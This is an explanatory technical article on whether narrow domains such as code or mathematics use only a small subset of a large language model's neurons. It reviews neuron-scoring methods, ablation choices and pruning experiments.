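# Task-Specific Pruning of Large Language Models: Does a Narrow Domain Use Only a Few Neurons?

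## What the claim says and which parts of a model it concerns

Task-specific pruning removes parts of a trained large language model so that the remainder serves one domain, such as code, mathematics or medicine. A general model covers all of these, so a user who needs only one still has to store and run the whole model. For example, a software firm that runs a coding assistant on its developers' laptops does not need the model's knowledge of drug interactions. If that knowledge sits in parts of the network that play no role in writing code, the firm could delete those parts without losing anything it needs.

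Pruning would save memory and time. To run a model, a computer has to hold its weights (the billions of numbers set by training) in memory and read nearly all of them again for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model writes. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) removed 35% of the neurons, the small computing units inside each layer, from 7-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5. Memory use fell from 14.26 to 10.56 gigabytes, and speed rose from 35.8 to 42.7 tokens per second. However, the version that specialises in mathematics dropped from 94% to 58% on a test of school word problems. If a narrow domain really uses only a small part of the network, it should be possible to get similar savings with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

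### From token to neuron

A language model represents each token of its input as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has two blocks. The attention block lets the vector at one position take in information from the tokens before it. The feed-forward block then processes each position by itself. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so the vector works as a running state, which researchers call the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the state after layer $i$ as

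$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of attention and $m^{(i)}$ the output of the feed-forward block. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary against the final state and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

The neurons are in the feed-forward block. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, split the block's output into a sum with one term per neuron:

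$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_j h_j v_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the neuron's activation, a number that changes from token to token, and $v_j$ is its output vector, which is learned in training and is the same for every input. A neuron affects the rest of the model only by adding more or less of this vector. Because the final scores depend on the running state, one can translate $v_j$ into the tokens it makes more likely. One output vector in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, raises the scores of "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". A model with 10 layers of 3,000 neurons makes 30,000 such additions for every token, and only a few have a high weight.

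Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 25 passages that activated each neuron most. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron responded to passages about television shows, another to passages about military bases. These results make it easy to imagine neurons for Python or pharmacology, which is a good part of the claim's appeal. But the experiment covered only each neuron's highest activations, and a neuron that activates most on television shows may have other functions at lower activations.

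Feed-forward blocks hold over two-thirds of the parameters and account for more than 80% of the arithmetic in larger models, according to *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026). Siam and colleagues pruned only these blocks and left attention alone, which is why removing 35% of the neurons saved about 26% of the memory.

### Why "active" needs a threshold

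In older models, a neuron's activation came from one multiplication followed by a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so the obvious way to define an active neuron was as one with an activation above zero. On a typical input, 10% to 50% of the 4,096 neurons in each layer of the Wikipedia model were active.

Most current models use a design that Shazeer (2020) tested in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. It gives each neuron two sets of input weights in place of one and multiplies the two results. The version that caught on, SwiGLU, computes the activations of a whole layer as

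$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad \mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

The sign $\odot$ means multiplication element by element, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. Each neuron has one row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and one row of $W_{\text{up}}$, and its output vector is one column of $W_{\text{down}}$. To keep the parameter count the same after adding the third matrix, Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer by a third. The gated versions still predicted missing text better, but he offered no explanation. *Prox* (2026) notes that SwiGLU is now the most widely adopted gated form, used by models including Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral.

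The change matters for pruning in two ways. The first is that a gated neuron can have a strongly negative activation as well as a strongly positive one, so the same neuron adds its output vector in some contexts and subtracts it in others (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*). Anyone who ranks neurons by activation therefore has to decide how to treat negative activations, and the usual choice is to ignore the sign.

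The other is that the product is exactly zero only by numerical accident. For large positive inputs SiLU behaves almost like ReLU, but for negative inputs its output only shrinks toward zero. SiLU(−1) is about −0.27 and SiLU(−5) is about −0.03. Ge (2026), in *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers*, trained a model with both kinds of unit and found that 85.75% of the activations from a squared version of ReLU were exactly zero, compared with about 0.00000118% of the SwiGLU activations, or roughly one in 85 million.

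So "active" in a current model means "above some cutoff", and somebody has to choose the cutoff. One method, TEAL, measures activations on about 20,000 tokens of text and sets a fixed threshold for each weight matrix. *Practical activation sparsity for quantized LLMs on personal devices* (2025) reports that TEAL can treat 40–50% of activations as zero with little loss in accuracy. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, use a relative rule. They keep the largest activations by absolute value until these make up a chosen share of the total, and set the others to zero. If six neurons have activations of 5, −3, 1, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, the absolute values add up to 10, and a share of 90% keeps the first three. They then raise the number of zeros until the model loses 1% of its performance and call that point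 the critical sparsity, which varied considerably from task to task. A claim that 10% of neurons are active on code is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced the figure.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models split the feed-forward layer into smaller blocks, called experts, and add a router, a small component that picks a few experts for each token. The largest model in Ge's study has 68 such experts in nearly every layer, plus one that every token uses. The router picks three of the 68, so a token passes through four experts per layer and uses about 124 million of the model's 1,029 million parameters. The other parameters still take up memory, since the next token may use different experts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who study a model of this type in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define a neuron within an expert as one hidden unit with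 a single activation, just as in a model without experts. Pruning such a model can therefore remove either individual neurons or whole experts.

### What pruning removes

Pruning means removing neurons, weights or experts from a trained model. The person pruning runs sample text, called the calibration set, through the model, scores each part, and makes a mask, which lists the parts to keep and the parts to remove. The calibration set for a mathematics model would contain mathematics problems, perhaps with other text for contrast. Siam and colleagues used 800 prompts from the target domain and 800 each from question answering and everyday dialogue.

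A static mask is the same for every input, so the computer can permanently drop the removed parts from memory. A dynamic mask changes with each token. It saves time because the computer skips multiplying by the weights of the neurons it leaves out, and in the ideal case skipping half the neurons halves the time these multiplications take. It does not by itself make the model smaller, so a firm that wants to fit a large model on a small machine needs a static mask that works for its whole domain.

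Deleting whole neurons is structured pruning. It removes each listed neuron's row of $W_{\text{gate}}$, row of $W_{\text{up}}$ and column of $W_{\text{down}}$. This leaves an ordinary feed-forward block with narrower matrices, so any software that ran the old model can run the new one at full efficiency. Siam and colleagues rounded the number of remaining neurons in each layer to a multiple of 128 because graphics processors multiply matrices of such sizes faster.

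Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in a matrix. This finer choice usually means less accuracy is lost for the same share of weights removed. But a matrix with scattered zeros takes up as much memory as before unless it is stored in a special format, which must also record the positions of the remaining weights. It may not run faster either. Graphics processors are fastest on solid blocks of numbers, and the standard routines for scattered ones can be slower than multiplying everything, zeros included, as Cetin and colleagues explain. They wrote their own routines for scattered zeros among activations, where the same difficulty arises. Even with over 99% of the activations at zero, their models ran at most 20.5% faster. The pruning ratio alone is therefore a poor guide to savings, and removing half the weights can save much less memory and time than removing half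 the neurons.

### Three readings of "only a few neurons"

The sentence "a domain activates only a small subset of neurons" can mean at least three things: that few neurons fire strongly on text from the domain, that few neurons are necessary, so removing them ruins the model's performance there, or that few neurons are sufficient, so all the others can be removed. Only the third would let the software firm delete most of its model, and the evidence people offer for it often supports one of the other two instead.

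An invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a model is writing code and must now close a bracket, and the correct choice is a round one. In a layer of ten neurons, two have large activations, and together they add 20 points to the round bracket's score and 20 to the square bracket's. The other eight have small activations, and each adds half a point to the round bracket. The rest of the network gives 10 points to the word "return".

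| Neurons kept | Round bracket | Square bracket | "return" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| Only the eight quiet ones | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Only the two strong ones | 20 | 20 | 10 |

With all ten neurons, the model picks the round bracket with a probability of about 98%. Without the two strong neurons it writes "return", so they are needed. With only those two, it is equally likely to pick either bracket, and half of the resulting programs will not run. Few neurons fire and few are indispensable, but the two strong ones are not enough, because the other eight make small contributions in the same direction that together settle the choice. Activation alone can also mislead, because a neuron contributes its activation times its output vector, and a modest activation on a long vector may outweigh a large one on a short vector.

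The inference can also fail across tokens. In a layer of 100 neurons, for example, only two might fire on any given token, with a different pair for each of fifty kinds of token, such as brackets, variable names and comments. Then 98% of the layer would be inactive on each token, but code as a whole would use every neuron, so any static mask would remove neurons that code needs.

Researchers who study the inner workings of models have made two of the readings precise. Arora and colleagues measure how well a set of neurons $C$ suffices by its faithfulness:

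$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{s(C) - s(\varnothing)}{s(M) - s(\varnothing)}$$

Here $s(M)$ is the score of the whole model on a task, $s(C)$ the score when only the neurons in $C$ work normally, and $s(\varnothing)$ the score when none do. A value of 1 means the neurons in $C$ alone match the whole model's score. Completeness, their measure of whether those neurons are needed, is the same fraction with $C$ switched off and all other neurons left on, and its ideal value is 0. On a test of whether a verb agrees with its subject, about 200 neurons came close to both ideals in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. This doesn't settle the question for pruning, because verb agreement in four sentence templates is much narrower than a domain, and the neurons outside the set were held at their average activations, which is gentler than deleting them.

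Pruning can show that a group of neurons is necessary for a task but not sufficient for it. When Siam and colleagues removed the 10% of neurons that their score ranked as most specific to the target task, accuracy fell to nothing, so the model needed those neurons. They were not sufficient, because removing the 35% ranked lowest reduced the mathematics model's accuracy by more than a third. A drop in accuracy after removal also doesn't prove that a neuron belongs to one domain, since a neuron that keeps sentences grammatical is needed in every domain.

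Researchers have taken four positions on where the sparsity lies. Some hold that each domain has its own small set of neurons, which one can find and keep while discarding most of the others. Others hold that the most important neurons are largely the same in every domain, so few of them are specific to a domain such as code or medicine. A third group, which includes Tigges and colleagues, finds the sparsity in single tokens, each of which depends on a few strong activations that change from one token to the next. A fourth group looks to mixture-of-experts models, where whole experts would specialize by domain and a user could drop those that the router seldom picks for a given domain.

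## How neurons are scored and removed for one domain

Supporters of all four positions run much the same experiment. They score the neurons on a calibration set, remove those with the lowest scores, and test the smaller model on tasks from the domain. Siam and colleagues call this selective pruning and compare it with random pruning, which removes neurons by chance, and reverse pruning, which removes those with the highest scores. Random pruning is an essential control because a large model can often lose a few neurons of any kind without much harm, so a score must do better than chance to be useful for finding a domain's neurons.

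The choice of tokens and the choice of score both affect which neurons go.

### Which tokens count

A neuron's score is nearly always an average or a sum over tokens, so it depends on which tokens are included. Siam and colleagues recorded activations only on the prompt. For their mathematics models, the prompt is the wording of a school problem, so the solution that the model has to write had no influence on the scores. They averaged each neuron's absolute activation over the tokens of each prompt, then gave every prompt equal weight regardless of length.

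Lim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming*, calibrated on both prompts and answers. Their calibration set was 24 problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, each followed by up to 2,048 tokens of the unpruned model's solution. The pruned model, Qwen3-14B, averaged 57.1% on a mathematics test and a science test when calibrated this way, and 30.2% when calibrated on the problems alone. Some of that gap could come from the smaller sample, since the problems alone contain fewer tokens.

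In *Think Before You Prune*, Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025) have the model read the prompt but score neurons only on the tokens of the answer, on the grounds that a model gets a problem right or wrong while it is writing. The same reasoning applies to a coding assistant that is often prompted in English and answers in Python, because scores from prompts alone would favour neurons that help it read English.

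Wang and colleagues calibrate on the model's own answers. Because pruning changes how a model writes, they have the partly pruned model write new answers at each stage. It seems less important that the text come from the same model that is being pruned. In *SparseDecoding* (2026), the pruned Qwen3-14B scored 4.18 on a writing test when calibrated on its own text and 4.13 when calibrated on text from the larger Qwen3-32B.

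### Five scores

To compare the scores, suppose a layer has five neurons, A to E, and the calibration set has two code prompts and two dialogue prompts, each one token long. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Neuron | Activations on code | Activations on dialogue | Length of output vector | One weight in that vector | Size of gradient on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.9 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
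| B | 0, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8, 1.0 | 0.1, 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| E | 0.2, 0.4 | 0, 0.2 | 4 | 3 | 0.1 |

**Mean absolute activation** is the simplest score. For neuron $j$ and $T$ tokens of domain text,

$$m_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |h_j(t)|$$

*Mini-GPTs* (Valicenti, Vidal and Patnaik, 2023) used a version of this method to make small models for law, medicine and the dialogue of a video game. It removed whatever fell below a fixed threshold, which makes the amount removed hard to predict. With a threshold of 0.001, the medical version of Phi-1.5 shrank by about 10%, while the medical version of a Llama model shrank by 0.2%. Siam and colleagues instead fix the share of neurons to remove.

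Averaging activations also gives low scores to neurons that matter a lot but only on a few tokens. A neuron with an activation of 10 on one token in a hundred and zero on the others has a mean of 0.1, while a neuron that is always at 0.5 has a mean five times higher. With the root mean square, the first neuron scores 1.0 and the second 0.5.

**Selectivity** is the score that Siam and colleagues use. It compares the domain with other text:

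$$S_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{domain}} - \mu_j^{\text{other}}}{\sigma_j + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu_j^{\text{domain}}$ and $\mu_j^{\text{other}}$ are the neuron's mean absolute activations on domain text and other text, $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation over all prompts of both kinds, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A positive score means the neuron is more active on domain text than on other text.

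Neurons A and B show a weakness of this score that Siam and colleagues admit. A averages 0.5 on code and 0.8 on dialogue, while B averages 0.1 and 0.4. Both have a difference of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.18, so both score −1.66, even though A is five times as active on code. Siam and colleagues blame this weakness for the way accuracy falls faster and faster as more neurons are removed. The first neurons removed are mostly redundant, but later ones include many that are moderately useful for the domain and slightly more active elsewhere.

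Another problem is that dividing by the standard deviation makes the score ignore the scale of a neuron's activations. If all of E's activations were a hundred times smaller, its score would stay the same, because the difference and the standard deviation would shrink together. Selectivity therefore measures how well a neuron's activation distinguishes code from dialogue. A neuron like D, equally active on both, scores zero even if the model needs it for every program it writes.

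The choice of contrast text matters for the same reason. Siam and colleagues excluded mathematics from the contrast text for their code models and code from the contrast text for their mathematics models, because the two domains probably rely on shared structures.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models*, use both domain text and general text without subtracting one score from the other. They score the model's weights separately on each and add the two scores where activations are about equally strong on both. This protects the shared parts of the network, which rank near the middle or lower by selectivity.

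**The contribution score** takes account of what a neuron adds to the running state, which is its activation times its output vector $v_j$:

$$I_j = \Big(\sum_{t} h_j(t)^2\Big)^{1/2}\,\lVert v_j\rVert$$

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with an extra factor for the router. Lim and colleagues average the squares without taking the root, which gives the same ranking within a layer. In the example, E ranks fourth by mean activation but first by this formula because its output vector is so long.

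It is less clear how much the vector's length adds in practice. Lim and colleagues removed the same number of neurons from the same layers of Qwen3-14B, using different scores to choose them. Ranking by squared activation alone left an average accuracy of 54.6%, compared with 57.1% for the full product. Repeated runs on the mathematics half of that average had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the 2.5-point difference could be due to chance. Ranking by the output vector alone was clearly worse, at 31.7%.

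**The Wanda score** is for single weights. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, designed it to improve on the older habit of deleting the smallest weights. Say a unit has two inputs, one with weight 1 and a typical value of 10, the other with weight 3 and a typical value of 0.5. The smaller weight carries 10 units of signal and the larger only 1.5, so deleting the smaller one is a mistake. Wanda multiplies the two numbers:

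$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

where $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$ and $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the root of input $j$'s summed squares over the calibration tokens. Sun and colleagues compare weights only with others that feed the same output, and remove the same share from each such group. Their calibration set is 128 passages of general web text.

The inputs to the matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ are the neurons' activations, and each neuron has one column. Squaring the Wanda scores in a column and adding them up gives $\sum_i W_{ij}^2\,\lVert h_j\rVert_2^2 = I_j^2$, so the contribution score is the Wanda score applied to a whole neuron. The two scores can still lead to different results, because Wanda may delete one weight of an important neuron and keep the others. In the example, Wanda ranks the weight shown for C last and deletes it because it is only 0.1, although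 C is the most active neuron on code.

**The first-order gradient score** estimates how much the loss would change if the neuron were gone. The gradient $\partial L/\partial h_j$ is the rate at which the loss changes as the activation rises. If that rate stayed constant all the way down to zero, removing the neuron would change the loss by $-h_j\,\partial L/\partial h_j$, and the score is the average size of this estimate:

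$$G_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left|h_j(t)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j(t)}\right|$$

This score depends on whether a neuron affects the next token, while the others depend on how active the neuron is and how long its vector is. Neuron E ranks last on this score because the long vector it adds to the running state points in a direction that hardly changes the prediction.

The gradient score has to take the absolute value of activation times gradient on each token before averaging over tokens. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) explains why. The product may be +0.4 on one token and −0.4 on the next, which averages to zero, but its absolute value averages 0.4. This answers a standard objection to the score, that a trained model sits near a minimum of its loss, where gradients average out to about zero. Tian and colleagues drop the first-order term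 for that reason and use the next term of the expansion, which depends on the curvature of the loss. Approximating the curvature by the average squared input gives the square of the Wanda score, up to a constant.

Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, square the product for a similar reason. They tested their scores on image classifiers by removing units, and the scores had a correlation of more than 93% with the measured effects. This is good evidence for the method, but the correlation may be different for a language model.

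The five scores rank the example as follows, with the rank in brackets.

| Neuron | Mean absolute activation | Selectivity | Contribution | Wanda (the one weight) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 (3) | −1.66 (tied 4) | 1.44 (2) | 0.36 (3) | 0.40 (3) |
| B | 0.10 (5) | −1.66 (tied 4) | 0.20 (5) | 0.18 (4) | 0.05 (4) |
| C | 0.90 (1) | 1.92 (1) | 1.28 (3) | 0.13 (5) | 0.90 (2) |
| D | 0.70 (2) | 0 (3) | 0.50 (4) | 0.40 (2) | 1.40 (1) |
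| E | 0.30 (4) | 1.41 (2) | 1.79 (1) | 1.34 (1) | 0.03 (5) |

Removing the two lowest entries removes B, or B's weight, under every score. The other entry removed is E under mean activation or gradient, A under selectivity, D under contribution, and C's weight under Wanda. Real layers have thousands of neurons, and the scores probably agree more often there, but "the neurons that code uses" always means the neurons that rank highest by a particular score.

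### Deleting the neurons

Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, each with 17,408 neurons, and its running state is a list of 5,120 numbers. Each neuron has a row of 5,120 weights in $W_{\text{gate}}$, another in $W_{\text{up}}$, and a column of the same length in $W_{\text{down}}$, so deleting one neuron removes 3 × 5,120 = 15,360 weights. Pruning must delete the same position from all three matrices, or the remaining neurons would be paired with the wrong output vectors.

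Methods also differ in how they spread the cuts across layers. Siam and colleagues remove the same share of neurons from every layer. Wang and colleagues rank parts from all layers together, so some layers lose more than others. Lim and colleagues cut only the 14 layers that change the direction of the hidden state least, removing 10,752 of the 17,408 neurons in each.

Pruning one such layer removes 10,752 × 15,360 ≈ 165 million of the 267 million weights in its feed-forward block, which saves 330 megabytes at two bytes per weight. The 14 layers together save 4.6 gigabytes, or 4.3 gibibytes, the slightly larger unit in which Lim and colleagues report memory. They measured a matching drop in peak memory, from 28.1 to 23.8 gibibytes. This many neurons can be removed because their scores are very uneven. When Lim and colleagues ranked neurons by contribution, the top 38.2% accounted for 89.4%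 of the total contribution.

### What a removal experiment measures

Deleting a neuron has the same effect as setting its activation to zero on every token, and for many neurons zero is an unusual value. If a neuron's activation is always 1.9 or 2.1, it gives the later layers almost no information, because it adds nearly the same vector every time. But those layers were trained with that vector present, so setting the activation to zero disrupts them on every token, while setting it to its mean of 2 barely affects them.

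The scores reflect the same distinction. Setting a neuron to zero produces an average squared change of $\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]\,\lVert v_j\rVert^2$ in the block's output, while setting it to its mean produces $\mathrm{Var}(h_j)\,\lVert v_j\rVert^2$. For the neuron above, the first is about 400 times the second. Neurons can also be deleted without losing their mean contributions, because adding one fixed vector of 5,120 numbers to the block's output replaces the means of all the deleted neurons.

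*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing an activation with its mean removes information that varies across the reference text and keeps information that is constant. This helps a researcher isolate one narrow skill, but it can mislead someone who wants a smaller model, because the constant part may include things the domain needs, such as general grammar. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a task-specific model has to keep more components to perform well if the missing ones are set to zero rather than to their means. So Arora and colleagues' set of about 200 neurons for verb agreement is probably smaller than a pruned model would need.

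The choice between setting units to zero and replacing them with a mean value matters more for some models than others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods on the 1% of hidden units most relevant to a grammar test. For Llama, Mistral and three other model families, whose units have average activations very close to zero, the performance drops under the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.988. For GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Replacing the chosen units with a mean value lowered performance by 7.88% on average, but doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%, so a random control is needed to judge how much of the drop comes from the choice of units.

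A neuron's activation can also be replaced with other values. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) covers the activation from a different input and a constant chosen to do the least damage, and *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) tests a neuron's most frequent value. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) uses the activation from a slightly altered version of the same problem, and reports similar results with zeros and means.

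Later layers can also make up for a missing part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model factual prompts, such as one about which sport a named player played. For each layer, they measured how much its output directly raised the score of the model's preferred token, and how far that score fell when they replaced the output with one from another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. It would be expected to be at least as large, because later layers also lose the original output. After they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more, and some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred token's score, lowered it less.

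McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, and the compensation may be weaker for single neurons. Wherever it occurs, a removal test underestimates the removed part's contribution. This helps pruning as long as the backup remains. Suppose neuron F adds 10 points to the right token's score, and neuron G adds 10 points only when F is missing. Removing either one alone leaves the score unchanged, so testing one neuron at a time would mark both as useless, even though removing both lowers the score by 10 points.

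The opposite can happen too. If two neurons always add equal and opposite vectors, each has a high contribution score and removing either one does harm, but removing both changes nothing. In general, the effect of removing a set $R$ of neurons from a layer is

$$\Big\lVert\sum_{j\in R} h_j v_j\Big\rVert^2 = \sum_{j\in R} h_j^2\lVert v_j\rVert^2 + \sum_{\substack{i,j\in R\\ i\neq j}} h_i h_j\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

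The common scores use only the first sum and leave out the cross terms between neurons, as *Subspace Node Pruning* (2024) notes. To test whether this matters, Lim and colleagues pruned two copies of a model, one using the contribution score and the other using a slower method that includes the cross terms. Both had an average accuracy of 68.1%. So the simple sum seems good enough within one layer, for neurons near the bottom of the ranking. The test doesn't cover neurons in different layers, where McGrath and colleagues saw the compensation.

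One remedy is to remove a few neurons at a time and score the rest again. Molchanov and colleagues compared this with trying every possible combination of units to remove in the first layer of a very small image classifier. The exhaustive search was not significantly better when only a few units were removed. For larger networks, they removed about 2% of the units per step and retrained briefly between steps, because they had seen the scores change during pruning. Siam and colleagues scored the neurons once, on the intact model, and then removed up to 35% of them, so their ranking does not account for changes in the remaining neurons' importance.

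## The view that each domain has its own small set of neurons

The simplest account of where a model's sparsity lies is that each kind of task uses its own subset of neurons. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) base this assumption in *SEAP* on the brain, where different regions become active for different tasks. Valicenti and colleagues give the example of a hospital, whose model needs common sense, logic and medical knowledge but has no use for options trading or Shakespeare. "Domain knowledge occupies a small fraction of model capacity," according to *DART-ing Through the Drift* (2026), a paper on removing neurons while the model runs.

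If this view is right, the same neurons should be active whenever a model works on code, and different ones when it chats. Deleting the code neurons should ruin the model's programs without affecting its conversation. A model that keeps little besides the code neurons should still write good programs. The software firm wants this last kind of model, but the results are weakest for that prediction.

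### Where the 85% and 92% figures come from

The best-known numbers in favour of small sets come from *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020). The study examined BERT and XLNet, two older models that researchers mostly used to label and classify text. It defines a neuron as one of the 768 numbers in the running state, counted separately at the input and after each of 12 layers, for a total of 9,984. These neurons are different from the hidden units of the feed-forward layer.

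To get the 85%, they recorded every neuron's value on about 44,000 tokens and grouped neurons whose values rose and fell together. They kept one random neuron per group and trained a simple classifier on the kept values for each of 11 tasks. Average accuracy with 15% of BERT's neurons was as good as with all of them, and XLNet needed only 8%. Neurons with a correlation of only about 0.3 could share a group, and the grouping used no information about the tasks. The 85% therefore measures how much neurons duplicate one another in general, not whether different tasks use different neurons.

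The 92% figure does apply to single tasks. Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons by their usefulness to one task's classifier, then looked for the smallest number that kept at least 97% of the accuracy achieved with all neurons. In BERT, splitting sentences into phrases needed the most, at 750 neurons, while deciding whether two questions mean the same thing needed only 10.

But the classifier only reads those 10 values, and most of BERT still has to run to produce them. For the tasks that classify whole sentences, Dalvi and colleagues had also fine-tuned the model (trained it further on the task) beforehand, which probably concentrated the relevant information in a few values near the output.

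Dropping layers did produce one real saving. For tagging words as nouns, verbs and so on, the input level and the first two layers of BERT were enough. This cut the weights used from 110 million to 37 million, and with 300 neurons feeding the classifier, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.9%. The sentence-level tasks needed an average of 11.6 of BERT's 13 levels and ran only 1.1 times faster. Writing a program or answering a medical question surely has more in common with the sentence-level tasks than with tagging nouns.

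Siam and colleagues cite both percentages as background for their pruning experiments. But a pruned code model has a harder task than Dalvi and colleagues' classifiers, because its remaining neurons must do all the computation.

### Do different tasks activate different neurons?

For each dataset, *SelectInfer* (2026) takes ten batches of ten prompts, lists the 40% of neurons that are most active on each batch, and measures how much the lists overlap. The overlap within a task ranged from 58.6%, for questions about everyday physical situations, to 69.5%, for news articles. The overlap between tasks was only 24–26%.

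Two random selections of 40% of a layer would share 16% of the layer's neurons on average. That is 40% of either selection, or 25% of the neurons that appear in at least one of them. By either measure, the lists for two tasks overlap no more than random lists would, which is surprising because all the tasks involve reading English. *SelectInfer* also reports general-purpose neurons that are active on every task. Including them would push the overlap above chance, so the comparison probably leaves them out.

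With that caveat, the result favours separate sets. However, the sets are not small, at 40% of the network, and they are not very stable. Even for the same task, changing only the ten prompts leaves the overlap 30% to 41% short of complete, which is a problem for a static mask.

Liang and colleagues compared the hidden states of LLaMA2-7B across 12 benchmarks. States for different tasks were mixed together in the early layers but separated in deeper layers into clusters by task type, such as mathematics or code. This is weaker evidence for domain-specific neurons than it may seem, because a model that responds differently to an equation and a story has to represent the difference somewhere, and it could do so while using mostly the same neurons for both.

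In a more informative transfer test, they pruned the model using one of 14 datasets at a time as the calibration set and then tested it on the other tasks. Pruning generally did less damage when the calibration data was of the same type as the test data. In several cases, calibrating on a related dataset worked as well as or better than calibrating on the test's own. Which parts of the network are important seems to depend more on the type of task than on the exact source of the text.

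### Destroying one skill and sparing the rest

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, aimed to make a model forget a dangerous skill while keeping its other skills, and used coding as a harmless stand-in. They worked with versions of OPT, Galactica, Pythia and RoBERTa, the largest with almost 7 billion parameters. They scored each neuron by dividing its mean absolute activation on code by its mean absolute activation on general text with most of the code filtered out. They then deleted the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest ratios, scored the rest again, and repeated this 50 times.

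Pruning separated the two skills to some extent. In the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT, next-token accuracy at an early stage had fallen by about 35% on code and 5% on general text. Later, it had fallen by about 80% on code and 20% on general text. If code had its own separate neurons, accuracy on code should have dropped almost to zero before accuracy on general text fell at all. Instead, both declined from the start, at different rates, with no sharp break.

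Two skills are easier to separate the more they differ. Pochinkov and Schoots also tried to remove Python while keeping other programming languages, and found these harder to separate than code and general text. A firm that wants a model only for Python can therefore expect to keep much of what the model uses for other languages.

They also compared feed-forward neurons with units inside the attention blocks, measuring the largest gap between accuracy lost on code and accuracy lost on general text. In OPT-1.3B the gap reached 59.6 points for feed-forward neurons and 28.4 for attention units. Galactica and RoBERTa showed smaller differences in the same direction, and in Pythia the two were about equal (46.2 and 46.6). This partly justifies the usual practice of pruning the feed-forward layers and leaving attention alone.

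Siam and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder, using the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of each. Under reverse pruning, the models were close to failure with only 5% of their neurons removed. At about 10%, their accuracy reached zero and they often wrote nonsense. Their answers to questions about a passage and their everyday dialogue changed much less. Selective pruning changed both more than reverse or random pruning did.

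Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation, in which one injury takes away skill X and mostly spares Y, while another does more harm to Y. It is the best argument for the view, and it depends on dialogue having survived. Collapse alone would prove little, since *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* describes a very small set of neurons, highly active in every kind of task, whose removal also breaks a model.

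It is hard to say how well performance on the other tasks survived. Siam and colleagues ran 200 prompts for each of the two other tasks and used automatic similarity measures to compare the pruned model's answers with the original model's. A high score means that the answer changed little, whether or not it was right. The two tasks, chat and reading comprehension, are also far from mathematics, and Siam and colleagues did not report how removing the mathematics neurons affected code. Neither mathematics nor code appeared in the other's contrast text, so many of the "mathematics" neurons may serve code as well. The models were also specialists from the start, so their neurons may be more sharply divided by domain than those of a general model.

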